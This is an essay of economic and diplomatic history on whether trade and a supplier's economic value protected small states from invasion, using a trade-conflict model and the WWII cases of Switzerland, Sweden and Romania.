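Most goods are harder to capture than oil, so trade in general should do more to keep the peace. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, found that two countries are less likely to fight when they trade more with each other, but more likely to when they trade more with the rest of the world.

In their model, two governments bargain over a dispute. Each knows more than the other about how well it would do in a war, and it may exaggerate its prospects to win a better deal. Sometimes the bargaining fails and they fight. The more they would lose by fighting, the more they will concede to avoid it. For two similar countries, the loss depends on

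σλ/(σ − 1) + bm − [λ/(σ − 1) − w]M.

Here m is the share of a country's income spent on imports from its opponent, and M is the share spent on imports from everyone else. War destroys a fraction λ of each country's productive capacity. It raises the cost of trading with the opponent by a proportion b and with everyone else by a proportion w. The parameter σ, which is always greater than 1, measures how easily one product can replace another.

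Buying more from an opponent (m) always makes war more costly. Buying more from other countries (M) makes it less costly, as long as war does little to raise the cost of that trade (w), because a country that buys mostly from elsewhere suffers less when war damages its own industries and its opponent's. Martin and colleagues found that the cost of trading with other countries did not rise significantly during a military dispute. Trade between the two countries in the dispute fell by 22 to 38 per cent, depending on the method, and stayed lower for at least ten years.

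They then tested the model on disputes from 1950 to 2000. Peace can encourage trade, so they followed the same pairs of countries over time and also looked for changes in trade that had causes unrelated to the dispute. Both effects held up. They estimate that thirty years of globalisation, which increased both kinds of trade, on balance raised the risk of conflict by about 20 per cent for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart. It made very little difference for more distant countries.

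These figures are an even less direct measure of conquest than those on oil, because Martin and colleagues also counted displays of force, such as mobilising troops or moving warships. Only 11 per cent of the conflicts in the sample used for their preferred estimates were wars.

If the model is right, a small state can become less safe when its powerful neighbour finds other suppliers or when the small state itself finds other customers. With other customers, it may worry less about losing the neighbour's business and refuse a concession that would have kept the peace. Selling to many countries helps a small state resist economic pressure from any one of them, but it could make a military crisis harder to settle.

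However, the model assumes that imports from one country can at least partly replace imports from another. Martin and colleagues point out that the effect of outside trade might be reversed for goods that buyers need in combination, such as the parts of a machine. A manufacturer that buys parts from a hundred countries still cannot finish its product if one part is missing, so the more it buys elsewhere, the more it loses when that part stops arriving. A state that supplies such a part might become safer as its neighbour trades more with the world. Martin and colleagues could not test this, because their figures combine trade in all goods, whether or not anyone else could supply them.

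## Switzerland in 1940: banking, Alpine railways and the German decision not to invade

Between June and October 1940, German staff officers drafted eight plans for invading Switzerland. The army stopped work on them in November, and Germany never attacked. Historians can therefore search German records for evidence of why a conqueror that considered invading a useful small state did not do so.

The surviving records suggest that Germany did not invade Switzerland because of the German army's priorities, Italy's wishes and the railways through the Alps. Many people think the reason was that Germany needed Swiss banks, but it made little use of them until the danger of invasion had passed.

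### What Switzerland supplied

Germany was short of foreign currency throughout the war, and holders of Swiss francs could still exchange them freely for gold or other money. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, sold gold to the Swiss National Bank for francs, which Germany spent on raw materials from countries such as Portugal. Portugal's central bank then used the francs to buy gold from the Swiss. Much of the gold Germany sold was looted from the central banks of conquered countries, and some came from victims of the extermination camps.

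The main source for the size of this trade is *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002), by the Independent Commission of Experts Switzerland – Second World War. The Swiss parliament set up the commission, better known as the Bergier Commission after its chairman, in 1996. The commission calculated that almost four-fifths of the gold the Reichsbank sent abroad went through Switzerland.

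Swiss factories also sold Germany weapons, machinery and aluminium, and Swiss power stations supplied electricity to aluminium works in southern Germany. These exports were small relative to the German war economy. A German memorandum of June 1943, quoted by the Bergier Commission, put Swiss deliveries of war material at 0.05 per cent of German production. In the first months of the war Germany did not try to buy Swiss arms, and nearly all Swiss arms exports went to Britain and France.

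The Swiss government helped Germany pay for Swiss goods through a clearing system, which offset what each country owed the other for imports. When Germany's side of the account ran short, the government guaranteed payment to Swiss exporters, in effect lending Germany the price of the goods.

Switzerland let Germany send coal and other goods to its ally Italy on two railway lines through the Alps. One ran through the Gotthard tunnel and the other through the Lötschberg and Simplon tunnels.

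Switzerland needed Germany at least as much as Germany needed it. It had hardly any coal, and after the fall of France it depended almost entirely on Germany and Italy for coal and imported food. On 11 June 1940, during trade negotiations, Germany applied the kind of pressure Hirschman described by drastically cutting its coal deliveries.

### The gold came after the danger

Most of the financial help reached Germany long after its officers had put the invasion plans away.

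| Period | German invasion planning | Swiss gold purchases and credit |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 1940 | None | The National Bank buys German gold worth 27.3 million francs |
| June to October 1940 | Eight plans | The National Bank buys no German gold before October, and in July sells Germany 19.5 million francs' worth; the government grants a credit of 150 million in August |
| July 1941 | Stopped | The government raises the credit to 850 million |
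| Late 1941 to 1943 | Stopped | Gold purchases reach their highest level |

The Swiss National Bank bought German gold worth 1,231.1 million francs during the war, about 2 per cent of it before France fell. Swiss commercial banks bought another 101.2 million francs' worth. Neither the National Bank nor the commercial banks bought any from the Reichsbank in the summer of 1940.

These figures are not exact. *Switzerland and Gold Transactions in the Second World War* (James and Tanner, 1998), the commission's interim report, explains that some records no longer exist and that a set of Reichsbank files disappeared in the 1950s, leaving only poor microfilms. But the gap between 27 million and 1,231 million is much too large for flaws in the records to explain.

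The historian Christophe Farquet makes the most detailed case against the banking explanation in *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940* (2022). He uses Swiss, British and French diplomatic records, and earlier research in German archives, and concludes that financial services played almost no part in keeping Switzerland independent.

The banks' behaviour supports this conclusion. In April 1940 they promised Britain a credit of 100 million francs, which they withdrew when Germany attacked in the west. That summer they lent Italy 125 million, but Germany did not ask for a similar loan. In September the Swiss foreign minister, Marcel Pilet-Golaz, tried to win over German diplomats in Bern by telling them that bankers were becoming less important in the Swiss economy. He probably would not have said this if he had thought the banks were protecting the country.

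Some historians argue that Germany spared Switzerland in 1940 because it foresaw how useful the banks would be. They often quote Emil Puhl, the vice-president of the Reichsbank, who said that the free exchange of the Swiss franc "constitutes a reason for leaving Switzerland free". The remark is known only from a letter by an official of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel that serves central banks. He had an interest in passing it on, because his bank was urging the Swiss not to restrict currency exchange. The remark also dates from November 1940, when the invasion planning was ending.

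Farquet concedes that Germany might have looked ahead in this way, but gives two reasons for doubt. In 1940 Germany could still use dollars and its own gold in most international markets, so it needed francs less than it would later. A free financial centre in the middle of Europe was also a nuisance to the German government, which wanted to control all payments on the continent.

The Netherlands is perhaps the best evidence against the theory. Germany used Dutch banks more than Swiss ones for its offshore business between the wars, but still invaded the Netherlands.

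### Why the German army went elsewhere

Farquet ranks German strategy and Swiss terrain first among the reasons Germany did not invade. Until June 1940 the German army was preparing to defeat France, and Switzerland was a poor route into it because the Jura mountains lie along most of the Franco-Swiss border. Germany invaded Belgium and the Netherlands partly to draw Allied troops north and then cut them off, but large armies could not have manoeuvred that way in Switzerland.

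No German plan for the attack on France included an invasion of Switzerland. Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, did not mention the country in his diary during the period. A neutral Switzerland also helped Germany by keeping the French from attacking from the south. In August 1939 Hitler told a Swiss diplomat that Switzerland "covers my flank".

Halder began to supervise plans for an invasion only after France had surrendered. His officers produced eight plans, and in six of them they judged that between 9 and 11.5 divisions would be enough, a small part of the army that had just beaten France. The German army clearly thought it could conquer Switzerland.

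It is less clear whether Hitler ever meant to invade Switzerland, since armies draw up many plans that they never use. He seems to have rejected an immediate attack but not to have ruled out breaking up the country. The historian Klaus Urner has argued that Hitler did want to invade. The armistice with France had mistakenly left a gap in the Axis ring near Geneva, through which the Swiss could trade with unoccupied France. Farquet thinks Urner reads too much into a few sources.

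By then an invasion had little military purpose. France was out of the war, and Switzerland's mountains would have slowed an attack and tied down many troops in an occupation. Germany needed some of those troops to prepare for a landing in Britain, and from the autumn it was preparing to attack the Soviet Union. The cost of conquest (K) was therefore fairly high, and Germany had little to gain by invading.

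The trade agreement Switzerland signed with Germany on 9 August does not seem to have changed the German army's thinking. Under it, the Swiss granted the 150 million francs of credit, stopped selling arms to Britain and let Germany supervise their foreign trade. Yet German officers completed one invasion plan on 8 August and another on 12 August. Staff officers may not have known of the agreement or may have been finishing work already under way, so the dates do not prove that it was useless. But they make it hard to argue that the agreement secured Switzerland's safety.

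### Italy and the Alpine tunnels

Italy is second in Farquet's ranking. From August the German plans assumed that Italian troops would take part, but the Italian government was much less keen. It had its own plans for Switzerland, mainly in case Germany moved first. Switzerland kept German power at some distance from Italy, and Mussolini's forces had just fought badly against France and were preparing for a campaign in the Balkans. The Germans doubted that the Italians could carry out their part of an invasion and expected disputes over the boundary between the two occupation zones.

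This was a form of restraint, but it had little to do with economic need. Italy wanted a buffer, and uninhabited neutral mountains might have served nearly as well as Switzerland did. Mussolini was not especially fond of the Swiss, and in 1941 he called their country an "anachronism".

The railways, which Farquet ranks third, are the best evidence that being needed helped Switzerland. Italy produced only about a fifth of the coal it used. Before the summer of 1940 three-quarters of the coal it received came by sea, but the British blockade then forced the traffic onto land. The Bergier Commission gives these amounts for the coal that crossed Switzerland:

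| Year | Coal carried through Switzerland to Italy (million tons) | Share of Italy's coal imports |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1.8 | 16.5% |
| 1940 | 4.8 | 35.3% |
| 1941 | 5.8 | 51.0% |
| 1942 | 5.1 | 47.9% |
| 1943 | 3.3 | 53.5% |

Unlike the gold trade, rail traffic through Switzerland to Italy was already growing quickly while German officers were drafting their invasion plans. It was also hard to replace. Germany sent most of its weapons for Italy over the Brenner pass in Austria, but the Brenner line was inferior to the electrified Swiss railways and would have had to carry much more coal. An interruption would have hurt Italy within months, much sooner than the loss of cotton hurt Britain.

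Germany might have captured the railways and run the trains itself, but it risked the Swiss blowing up the tunnels first. Such a demolition threat works better with a tunnel than with a mine, because a blocked tunnel is worthless until it is reopened.

At least one senior German official took the threat to the Alpine tunnels seriously. On 8 October 1940 Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary at the German foreign ministry, wrote to the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, to argue against an invasion. He thought the Swiss could not seriously resist but "would probably blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels after all". The French ambassador had made the same point two months earlier, adding that German trade with Italy would then depend on the Brenner alone.

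The letter is much better evidence than Puhl's remark. Weizsäcker wrote it to his minister while the army was still working on its plans. It shows that a German official used the tunnels as an argument against invasion, but not that the argument persuaded Hitler. Weizsäcker had also been Germany's envoy in Bern for several years and may have been looking for reasons to leave the country alone. He began with Italy, calling Switzerland first of all a German-Italian problem, because the Italians wanted a border far to the north.

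The Swiss were not ready to carry out the threat. According to the Bergier Commission, mining the tunnels was expensive, technically difficult and dangerous for rail traffic, and the railway companies' supporters opposed it. Engineers had only partly mined the tunnels by the summer of 1942, but the Germans seem to have believed from 1940 that the charges were already in place. The threat may therefore have worked before the Swiss could carry it out, but it depended on German spies not discovering this.

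The threat also had a limit, because near the end of June 1940 the chief German trade negotiator warned the Swiss that Germany would treat closing a line as a cause for war. Switzerland could therefore use the tunnels to deter an invasion, but could not safely close them to win better terms in a trade dispute. The Bergier Commission found that it never tried to. Swiss negotiators did not use coal transit as leverage, even though Germany repeatedly delayed Switzerland's own coal to put pressure on them. The railways gave the Swiss some protection as long as the lines stayed open, which is similar to the earlier point that an irreplaceable supplier is safe only below a certain price.

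Germany needed a working rail route through the Alps, and the Swiss mattered mainly because they could destroy it. If Germany had been able to seize both lines intact, it would have had little economic reason to leave Switzerland independent.

The two main sources seem to disagree about whether finance or transit mattered more to Germany. The Bergier Commission reports that German authorities thought transit more vital than Swiss arms or electricity, and almost as important as Swiss financial services. Farquet puts transit far above finance. Much of the difference probably arises because the commission was describing the whole war and Farquet only 1940. By 1942 Germany was selling large amounts of gold for francs, and its officials had good reason to value the banks highly.

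### The army as a deterrent

Many Swiss grew up with a different explanation, that their army had deterred Germany by threatening heavy losses, and some evidence supports it. Switzerland had about 450,000 men under arms in early June 1940, more than a tenth of its population. Its pilots shot down German aircraft that entered Swiss airspace. In May, British censors reading intercepted letters from Switzerland found none suggesting that the country should surrender at once. After France fell, the Swiss commander, General Henri Guisan, decided to concentrate the army in a mountain stronghold, the *réduit national*, from which it could fight on and destroy the railways.

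Farquet replies that the army was weakest when the danger was greatest. On 6 July the government began sending soldiers home, and the number still in service fell to about 150,000. Germany had wanted this, and Farquet sees it as an attempt to appease a neighbour the Swiss could no longer hope to fight. Guisan's stronghold was not ready in the summer of 1940. Retreating to it would also have meant giving up the main cities and most of the country, and German officers thought they could simply besiege it. Even before the demobilisation, Allied and Swiss observers expected the army to hold out for about two days without French help. *The Economics of Neutrality* (Golson, 2011) lists Switzerland as having no tanks in 1939, when Germany had 4,700.

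This is a strong reply to the claim that the army alone saved Switzerland, but it does not show that the army had no effect. Mountains slow an invader much more when soldiers defend the passes, so some of the effect Farquet credits to terrain may be due to them. German planners still expected the Swiss to fight. Farquet accepts that this may have had a slight influence, and wonders what Germany would have done if Switzerland had looked as easy to conquer as Denmark. The threat to blow up the tunnels also depended on soldiers staying long enough to set off the charges.

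### Whether concessions helped

The economic historian Eric Golson makes the best general case that trade protected the wartime neutrals. Golson's model is close to the comparison of trade and seizure set out earlier. Let X be what a warring power would gain from invading a neutral, after its costs, and let Z be the value of the trade, labour and credit that the neutral offers. The power will leave the neutral alone if

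Z > X.

A neutral country has a harder task when two sides are at war, because each side also objects to what the other receives. The neutral has to offer each side enough extra to outweigh the harm done by its trade with the other. This helps explain why Germany demanded in August 1940 that Switzerland stop selling arms to Britain, and why the Swiss tried to keep at least a little British trade. Britain tolerated Switzerland's agreement with Germany, partly because Switzerland was a useful base for British intelligence services.

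Golson argues that Switzerland, Sweden and Spain all survived by making Z large enough. The most striking sign of this in Switzerland's case is the unpaid German debt mentioned earlier, which was nearly 10.7 per cent of Swiss GDP, more than a government would lend to a dangerous neighbour merely for profit. According to the World Economic Forum column, even promises could be useful. Switzerland promised Germany thousands of workers, but only 1,800 went.

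The argument's weakness is that Z, the value of Swiss concessions to Germany, can exceed X, the net value of conquest, for two different reasons. Suppose the concessions were worth 20. If conquest would have been worth 15, the concessions kept Germany out. If conquest would have left Germany worse off, with X at −5, Germany would have stayed out even if the Swiss had offered nothing. The trade statistics would look the same in both cases. Golson describes Switzerland as costly to invade and of limited strategic value, which fits the second case at least as well as the first.

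Golson infers what governments wanted mainly from what they traded, on the principle that choices reveal preferences more reliably than diplomats' words. This method is useful for finding out what the Swiss gave up and whom they supplied, but not for explaining why Germany did not invade. Golson acknowledges that nobody knows precisely what other kinds of pressure were involved.

Bond prices have the same limitation. Golson cites research by Bruno Frey and Marcel Kucher, who found that investors in Swiss bonds saw little risk of invasion after June 1940. Golson treats this as a sign that the concessions were working. But bond prices show only how much danger investors saw, and Switzerland's geography could also have reassured them.

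Most of the debt also dates from after July 1941, when Germany was fighting the Soviet Union. Swiss credit and gold purchases may have discouraged Germany from reviving its invasion plans in those years, and Farquet's evidence from 1940 cannot rule this out. But Farquet argues that Switzerland faced a real military threat only in the summer of 1940. If that is right, the later concessions probably did more to keep coal and food arriving than to prevent an invasion.

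Neither side can produce a document in which Hitler gives his reasons. Farquet's case is strongest where it rests on dates, because gold that Germany had not yet sold could have influenced the decision only if Germany already expected to sell it. Farquet's ranking of strategy, Italy and the railways is a judgement, and another historian could reasonably rank the railways higher. The Bergier Commission is a good authority on what Switzerland supplied and when, but it examined deterrence only in connection with gold and rail transit. It wrote that Switzerland owed its escape chiefly to Allied fighting and good fortune.

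Switzerland is also a weaker test than Sweden of whether a supplier's value can protect it. Germany could do without most of what the Swiss made, but it relied on Swedish iron ore, which gave Sweden more to bargain with.

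## Swedish iron ore and Romanian oil in the Second World War

Germany bought iron ore from Sweden and oil from Romania for most of the Second World War, and it would have struggled without either. Sweden kept its borders and stayed out of the fighting. Romania lost land to three neighbours in 1940, went to war on Germany's side and became a target for Allied bombers. Germany needed both countries at the same time, so much of the difference must have another cause.

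### Ore that Germany could not easily replace

Most of Sweden's exported ore came from Lapland and was about 60 per cent iron (Dahlquist, *Oil and Iron*, 2024). A furnace charged with rich ore produces more iron from the same coke, labour and running time, and Germany was short of all three. Fritz (1979), in *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II*, puts the saving at 2 million tons of coal a year, along with the workers who would have mined and moved it. A German steel-industry study of 1935–36, which Golson cites, estimated that a ton of pig iron cost about 46 Reichsmarks to make with Swedish ore and 97 with German ore.

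Some Swedish ore also contained very little phosphorus, an element that makes steel brittle. German arms makers needed these grades for high-quality steel and could get them only from Sweden. Fritz quotes a German phrase describing them as *nicht ersetzbar*, "not replaceable".

Fritz measures Germany's ore supply by the iron it contained, which allows a fair comparison between rich and poor ores. The shares in the last column are calculated from those figures.

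| Year | Total supply (million tons of iron) | From annexed or controlled lands | From Sweden | Swedish share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 15.1 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 41% |
| 1940 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 40% |
| 1941 | 18.7 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 27% |
| 1942 | 18.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| 1943 | 20.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 27% |
| 1944 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 24% |

Sweden's share of Germany's iron ore supply fell by a third between 1940 and 1941, although Sweden shipped almost as much ore as before. Germany had conquered France and Luxembourg, whose ore it used to buy, and now counted their mines as part of its own territory or sphere of influence. This reduced its dependence on Sweden, but the conquered mines could not supply low-phosphorus ore.

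German industry could have managed without Swedish ore for some months. In the winter of 1939–40 ice closed Luleå, the main Swedish ore port on the Baltic, and Dahlquist reports that German stocks fell from 4.2 million tons in 1939 to 1.8 million by April. The mills could still have run for a while on what remained. The historian Alan Milward argued in 1967 that Sweden could not have stopped the war by withholding its ore, and Golson agrees that the ore was not crucial to Germany in the short term.

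### The price of dependence

Sweden had almost no coal of its own. Before the war it bought 38 per cent of its supply from Britain, 32 per cent from Poland and only 17 per cent from Germany. Germany conquered Poland in 1939. In April 1940 it invaded Denmark and Norway and closed the Skagerrak, the strait that leads from Sweden's west coast to the North Sea. From then on, Sweden had to get its coal from Germany or German-held Poland.

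German negotiators used this position to raise their prices, especially in 1940. Fritz gives these indices, with 1938 as 100:

| | 1939 | Second half of 1940 | August 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore sold to Germany | 91 | 94 | 99 |
| All Swedish exports to Germany | 93 | 106 | 112 |
| Coal and coke bought from Germany | 114 | 179 | 216 |
| All Swedish imports from Germany | 106 | 153 | 182 |

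By August 1941 a typical load of Swedish exports bought only about three-fifths as many German goods as in 1938, and a ton of ore bought less than half as much coal. That autumn Sweden also had to start lending Germany money for its purchases, which Germany eventually repaid in gold. Fritz thinks Sweden still did well compared with Finland and Switzerland.

Golson thinks the terms were better than this and concludes that Germany did not materially exploit Sweden. Golson's indices for 1941 are 134 for export prices and 153 for import prices, a much smaller gap. However, these indices measure value per ton, and Sweden was exporting more light, expensive goods and importing more heavy, cheap ones. This shift would raise the export index and lower the import index even if no price had changed. Golson acknowledges that this biases the figures, and the bias makes Sweden's terms look better than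 they were.

The sources also disagree about the price of the ore. Golson writes that Sweden held it steady until 1945, but Golson's index for minerals, which were mostly ore, rises from 97 in 1941 to 118 in 1944. Dahlquist gives a range of 10 to 25 per cent, apparently for increases during 1942. Whichever is right, the ore price rose much less than the coal price had.

Selling ore at a low price reduced Sweden's income but probably made the country safer, because Germany had less to save by seizing the mines. Germany was paying little more for Swedish ore than before the war, and far less than it cost to use its own. Germany would also have needed troops for an invasion and an occupation.

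### Allied and German plans for the mines

Germany's need for the ore gave Britain and France a reason to attack Sweden. Britain took only about 12 per cent of Sweden's ore exports before the war and could do without them. It wanted to deprive Germany of the ore, which makes its plans a case of denial seizure. Even before the war, a British official visiting Stockholm warned the Swedes that Britain would probably have to destroy their mines.

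*Justifiable caution* (Gilmour, 2025) brings together the military plans that each side made for Sweden. The Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939, and in January the Allies asked Norway and Sweden to let an expeditionary force cross their territory to help the Finns. The force would land at Narvik, the ice-free Norwegian port from which Swedish ore left in winter, and follow the ore railway inland. Its real aim was to seize the railway and the mines, and helping Finland mattered much less. One or two brigades would go to the mines at Gällivare, with two divisions behind them. A larger force of four to six divisions would enter southern Sweden to help the Swedes fight the German counterattack the Allies expected.

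Norway and Sweden refused to let a British and French expedition cross their territory to Finland. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, argued that this was no reason to cancel the expedition, and the British government approved it on 12 March 1940. The government called it off because Finland made peace with the Soviet Union.

The Allies revived the plan within weeks. They now planned to land if Germany invaded Norway or seemed about to, and eventually send as many as 150,000 men. By 7 April British troops were aboard ship in Scotland, but the German fleet was already on its way to Norway, and the Royal Navy put the soldiers ashore to pursue it. The German invasion secured Narvik and ended any real chance of an Allied march to the mines. Some British officials still hoped for a battle there. In May the most senior official at the Foreign Office wrote that "the best thing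 that could happen would be a Swedish-German war".

In February 1940 planners in the German armed forces proposed sending a commando force to guard the ore railway between Luleå and Narvik, without occupying the rest of Sweden. German military intelligence prepared to sabotage the mines, the railways and their power supply if the Allies landed in Norway. Hitler rejected these ideas because they might give away the coming invasion of Norway, and decided instead to have German diplomats press Sweden to guard the sites better.

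Each side was ready to wreck the Swedish iron mines to keep the other from using them. A Swedish threat to destroy them might therefore have deterred Germany, but not the Allies.

### Why Germany left Sweden alone

Under Germany's plan for invading Norway, German diplomats were to tell Sweden that pro-German neutrality and full delivery of all promised goods were "the sole road to preservation of its independence". No other German document in Gilmour's account ties Sweden's survival so directly to its exports. However, this was a threat, and Germany may not have intended to carry it out.

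Gilmour finds no evidence of any German plan to invade Sweden in 1940, and the main archive of German air force operations contains no target planning for Sweden until 1943. Historians therefore have no shelved plan that might show how much the ore protected Sweden. For Switzerland, which Germany also spared, they can study eight invasion plans and a letter arguing against using them.

Gilmour argues that Germany did not invade because it could get what it wanted with threats and needed its divisions for the attack on France. This is persuasive, but part of what Germany wanted was ore, which it was already receiving. An invasion in the spring of 1940 would have risked interrupting deliveries when German stocks were very low. The sabotage plan suggests that German officers knew how easily a few explosions could stop the mines, the trains or the electricity. The ore probably made an invasion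 less attractive, although nobody can say by how much.

In March 1943 Hitler complained that the Swedes were secretly helping the enemy and could see "that I can do nothing to them". German commanders feared that the Allies would land in Scandinavia, so they ordered a study of how to attack Sweden if that happened. The officer in charge, von Schell of the 25th Panzer Division, proposed a fast armoured thrust through central Sweden. He had gathered reserves, but in August the army began sending them to Denmark, France and Russia. In December the German commander in Norway concluded that an invasion with only two spare divisions would bog down, though a full armoured corps might succeed.

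These officers were considering troops rather than ore. Sweden had 367,000 men under arms in July 1943, and foreign observers thought it could resist an attack for one to three months. Germany's need for Swedish ore may have protected Sweden more in 1940, when Sweden was weak and Germany had forces to spare.

Germany soon wanted more from Sweden than ore. In April 1940 it asked to send troops and supplies to Norway on Swedish railways. Sweden refused while the Norwegians were still fighting, but gave way in June after they had surrendered. The prime minister, Per Albin Hansson, admitted privately that this departed from neutrality. By Dahlquist's count, more than 2 million German soldiers eventually travelled to or from Norway through Sweden.

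A year later Germany demanded passage for an armed division of 14,712 men travelling from Norway to Finland to join the attack on the Soviet Union. Sweden agreed again, although Gilmour finds no sign that Germany had planned what to do if Sweden refused. The Swedish government also censored newspapers and cultural events to keep people from criticising Hitler in public.

Sweden refused some German demands. Late in 1941 it turned down further requests for transit and equipment, and its commander-in-chief noted that nobody had yet mentioned reprisals. Golson points out that Sweden had lost its Allied customers and could have increased its ore exports to Germany and German-occupied countries by about 73 per cent. Instead, from 1940 on, it kept the tonnage below its 1938 sales to Germany in every year except 1943. In August 1943 it stopped carrying German troops.

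Hansson told an acquaintance in 1942 that Sweden could not physically have resisted if Germany had pressed extreme demands. The Swedes kept their territory and their lives but lost part of their freedom to decide policy.

### Ball bearings and the case for substitutes

Mancur Olson argued in a 1963 book on how Britain fed itself in wartime that governments on both sides were usually wrong to think that cutting off an essential supply would cripple an enemy. He held that only some uses of a good are essential. According to the VoxEU commentary, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its flour, fats, cheese and sugar before the Second World War. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first months, but people were eating about as many calories as before. The government rationed the more luxurious foods and never had to ration bread or potatoes.

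If belligerents can find substitutes for almost anything, a neutral supplier has much less power than its customers fear. Sweden's ball bearings are a hard test of this argument, because aircraft engines, tanks and guns all need bearings, and the Swedish company SKF and its foreign subsidiaries had a near-monopoly on high-quality production in Europe.

Golson (2012) calculates in *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?* that SKF and its subsidiaries provided about 58 per cent of Germany's bearings and 31 per cent of Britain's. Most of the German bearings came from factories at Schweinfurt that SKF owned but did not run, and some of the British ones came from a factory at Luton that it partly owned. Direct exports from Sweden made up only about 10 per cent of Germany's supply and 15 per cent of Britain's. The Swedish government could stop those exports, but it would have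 struggled to stop production in Schweinfurt or Luton. When a company builds factories in its customers' countries, its home country loses some of the protection the product might have given it.

In 1944 the Allies tried to stop the direct exports to Germany. American and British negotiators paid SKF 22 million kronor in cash, and offered it other benefits, to limit its deliveries severely for six months from April. Fritz's figures show how much changed:

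| Swedish exports to Germany (tons) | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | 6,129 | 1,016 |
| Steel for making ball bearings | 12,520 | 20,820 |

Sweden sent Germany fewer bearings but much more of the steel to make them, as well as extra machinery, and the Allies did not know. According to Golson's earlier thesis, German production of arms, aircraft and tanks in 1944 averaged 25 per cent above the 1943 level, although the factories had probably used up some of their stocks of bearings.

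German industry coped, as Olson would have expected. But the substitutes for Swedish bearings came partly from Sweden, so the episode does not show how Germany would have managed if Sweden had stopped selling it bearings, steel and machinery all at once.

Britain found substitution harder. At times up to 10 per cent of its aircraft production and hundreds of tanks were waiting for Swedish bearings. The United States, itself short of bearings, could meet only about a tenth of British needs, and its factories made no suitable replacements for Swedish metric sizes. When British firms tried to make their own substitutes for SKF's machines and parts, more of the output failed inspection and other equipment wore out faster. Britain therefore sent fast boats and aircraft through the German blockade to fetch bearings from Sweden. The Swedish government allowed this without asking Germany, partly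 because it needed the fuel the Allies supplied in return.

Golson is inconsistent about what a complete Swedish embargo would have done. In his thesis he writes both that it would probably have altered the course of the war and that it would only have slowed the war effort. In the 2012 article he takes a middle position, that either side could have overcome a shortage only through long-term changes to its industry. If so, Olson would be right about the eventual outcome, but a government at war may not have the years those changes would take.

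The ore trade fits Olson's distinction between essential and inessential uses more neatly. The Allies made Sweden cut its ore exports to Germany from 10 million tons to 7 million for 1944. Germany protested but accepted the cut, because Sweden had promised to deliver the low-phosphorus ore in full. Threatening to withhold 3 million tons of ordinary ore would have given Sweden little leverage. Sweden had more leverage from the irreplaceable low-phosphorus grades but did not use it.

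### Romania's oil and its neighbours

Romania's oil was about as important to Germany as Sweden's ore. Germany made most of its own fuel, mainly from coal. According to Dahlquist, German output in 1943 was 7.6 million tons, and Romania delivered 2.4 million tons to Germany and its armies, roughly a quarter of the combined total. In 1941 Romania had supplied about a third.

Both sides competed for Romania's oil before the war. On 23 March 1939 Romania signed a long-term economic treaty that gave Germany access to its oil industry. Three weeks later Britain and France guaranteed Romania's independence. The Romanian foreign minister, Grigore Gafencu, correctly doubted that they could protect the country.

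Britain was a doubtful protector for Romania. It bought Romanian oil to keep it from Germany, and planned to destroy the oilfields and refineries if that failed. It asked the Romanian government to help with the destruction and offered to pay for the damage, but the Romanians refused. British saboteurs also tried to block the Danube, a main route for oil to Germany, by dumping rocks and sinking barges. Romania, like Sweden, had become a target for Britain because Germany needed its exports.

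Romania declared itself neutral when the war began. Then the Soviet army invaded eastern Poland, which lengthened the border between Romania and the Soviet Union. Romania urgently wanted weapons, and Germany could deliver them quickly in exchange for oil. According to Dahlquist, Germany gained control of Romanian oil production and distribution through these arms deliveries.

Romania's oil did not protect its borders. In June 1940, after the fall of France had made the western guarantee worthless, the Soviet Union took Bessarabia and northern Bukovina. In August Germany and Italy awarded northern Transylvania to Hungary, and in September Romania gave southern Dobruja to Bulgaria. Romania kept its main oilfields, around Ploieşti, north of Bucharest. Germany needed the oil, and a war between Romania and Hungary might have cut off the supply. Giving part of Romania to Hungary was one way to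 prevent that war, so the oil may even have made the loss of territory more likely.

Romania joined the Axis in November 1940 and took part in the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Its oil deliveries to Germany rose from about 1.2 million tons in 1940 to nearly 3 million in 1941. German firms acquired French-owned refineries, and about 50,000 German air force personnel were eventually defending the oil industry.

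As Germany's ally, Romania could evidently raise its prices more than neutral Sweden could, but it was not free to stop selling. Dahlquist reports that Romanian oil prices rose by 200 per cent in 1942, far more than the price of Swedish ore. Germany responded by raising the prices of the goods it sold to Romania. Oil deliveries also fell that year, to 2.2 million tons, partly because Romania was using more oil itself. According to Dahlquist, Hitler threatened to invade whenever the Romanian government decided to reduce supplies.

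Allied bombers reached Ploieşti in June 1942 and did little damage. A larger raid in August 1943 cut the output of several refineries, but they recovered. From the spring of 1944 the Allies bombed the area day and night, and fuel deliveries collapsed.

The Allies never bombed the Swedish mines, although Britain had threatened to bomb Sweden over iron ore and the United States had threatened to do so over ball bearings. Sweden was neutral, and by 1944 it got 93 per cent of its imported mineral oil from the Allies, so they could put pressure on it by threatening to cut off its fuel. They could not put the same pressure on Romania.

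### Why the outcomes differed

Geography explains much of why Germany stationed troops in Romania but not in Sweden. Romania shared a long border with the Soviet Union, while Finland lay between the Soviet Union and Sweden. When the Soviet army moved into Bessarabia, it came closer to the oil fields around Ploieşti, which gave Germany a strong reason to send troops to Romania. Germany had less reason to send them to Sweden once it held Norway and Denmark and the Allies could no longer easily reach the mines.

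The Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria also had claims on Romania's land. These claims dated from before the oil became so important to Germany, and selling oil did nothing to settle them. No neighbour was making similar claims on Sweden. A state in Romania's position needs a protector as well as customers, and in late 1940 only Germany, its biggest customer, was able and willing to protect it. Unlike Sweden, Romania then also had territory to win back from the Soviet Union.

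The eastern front began at Romania's border in 1941 and returned there in 1944. Germany needed Romania as a base and its army as an ally, so Romania could hardly have stayed neutral through trade. Sweden was across the Baltic from the fighting, and Germany needed only a right of passage through it.

Two countries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Sweden's growing army and Romania's decision to invade the Soviet Union must also have had some effect. But Germany's need for Romanian oil cannot explain why Romania fared worse, since Germany needed Swedish ore about as much.

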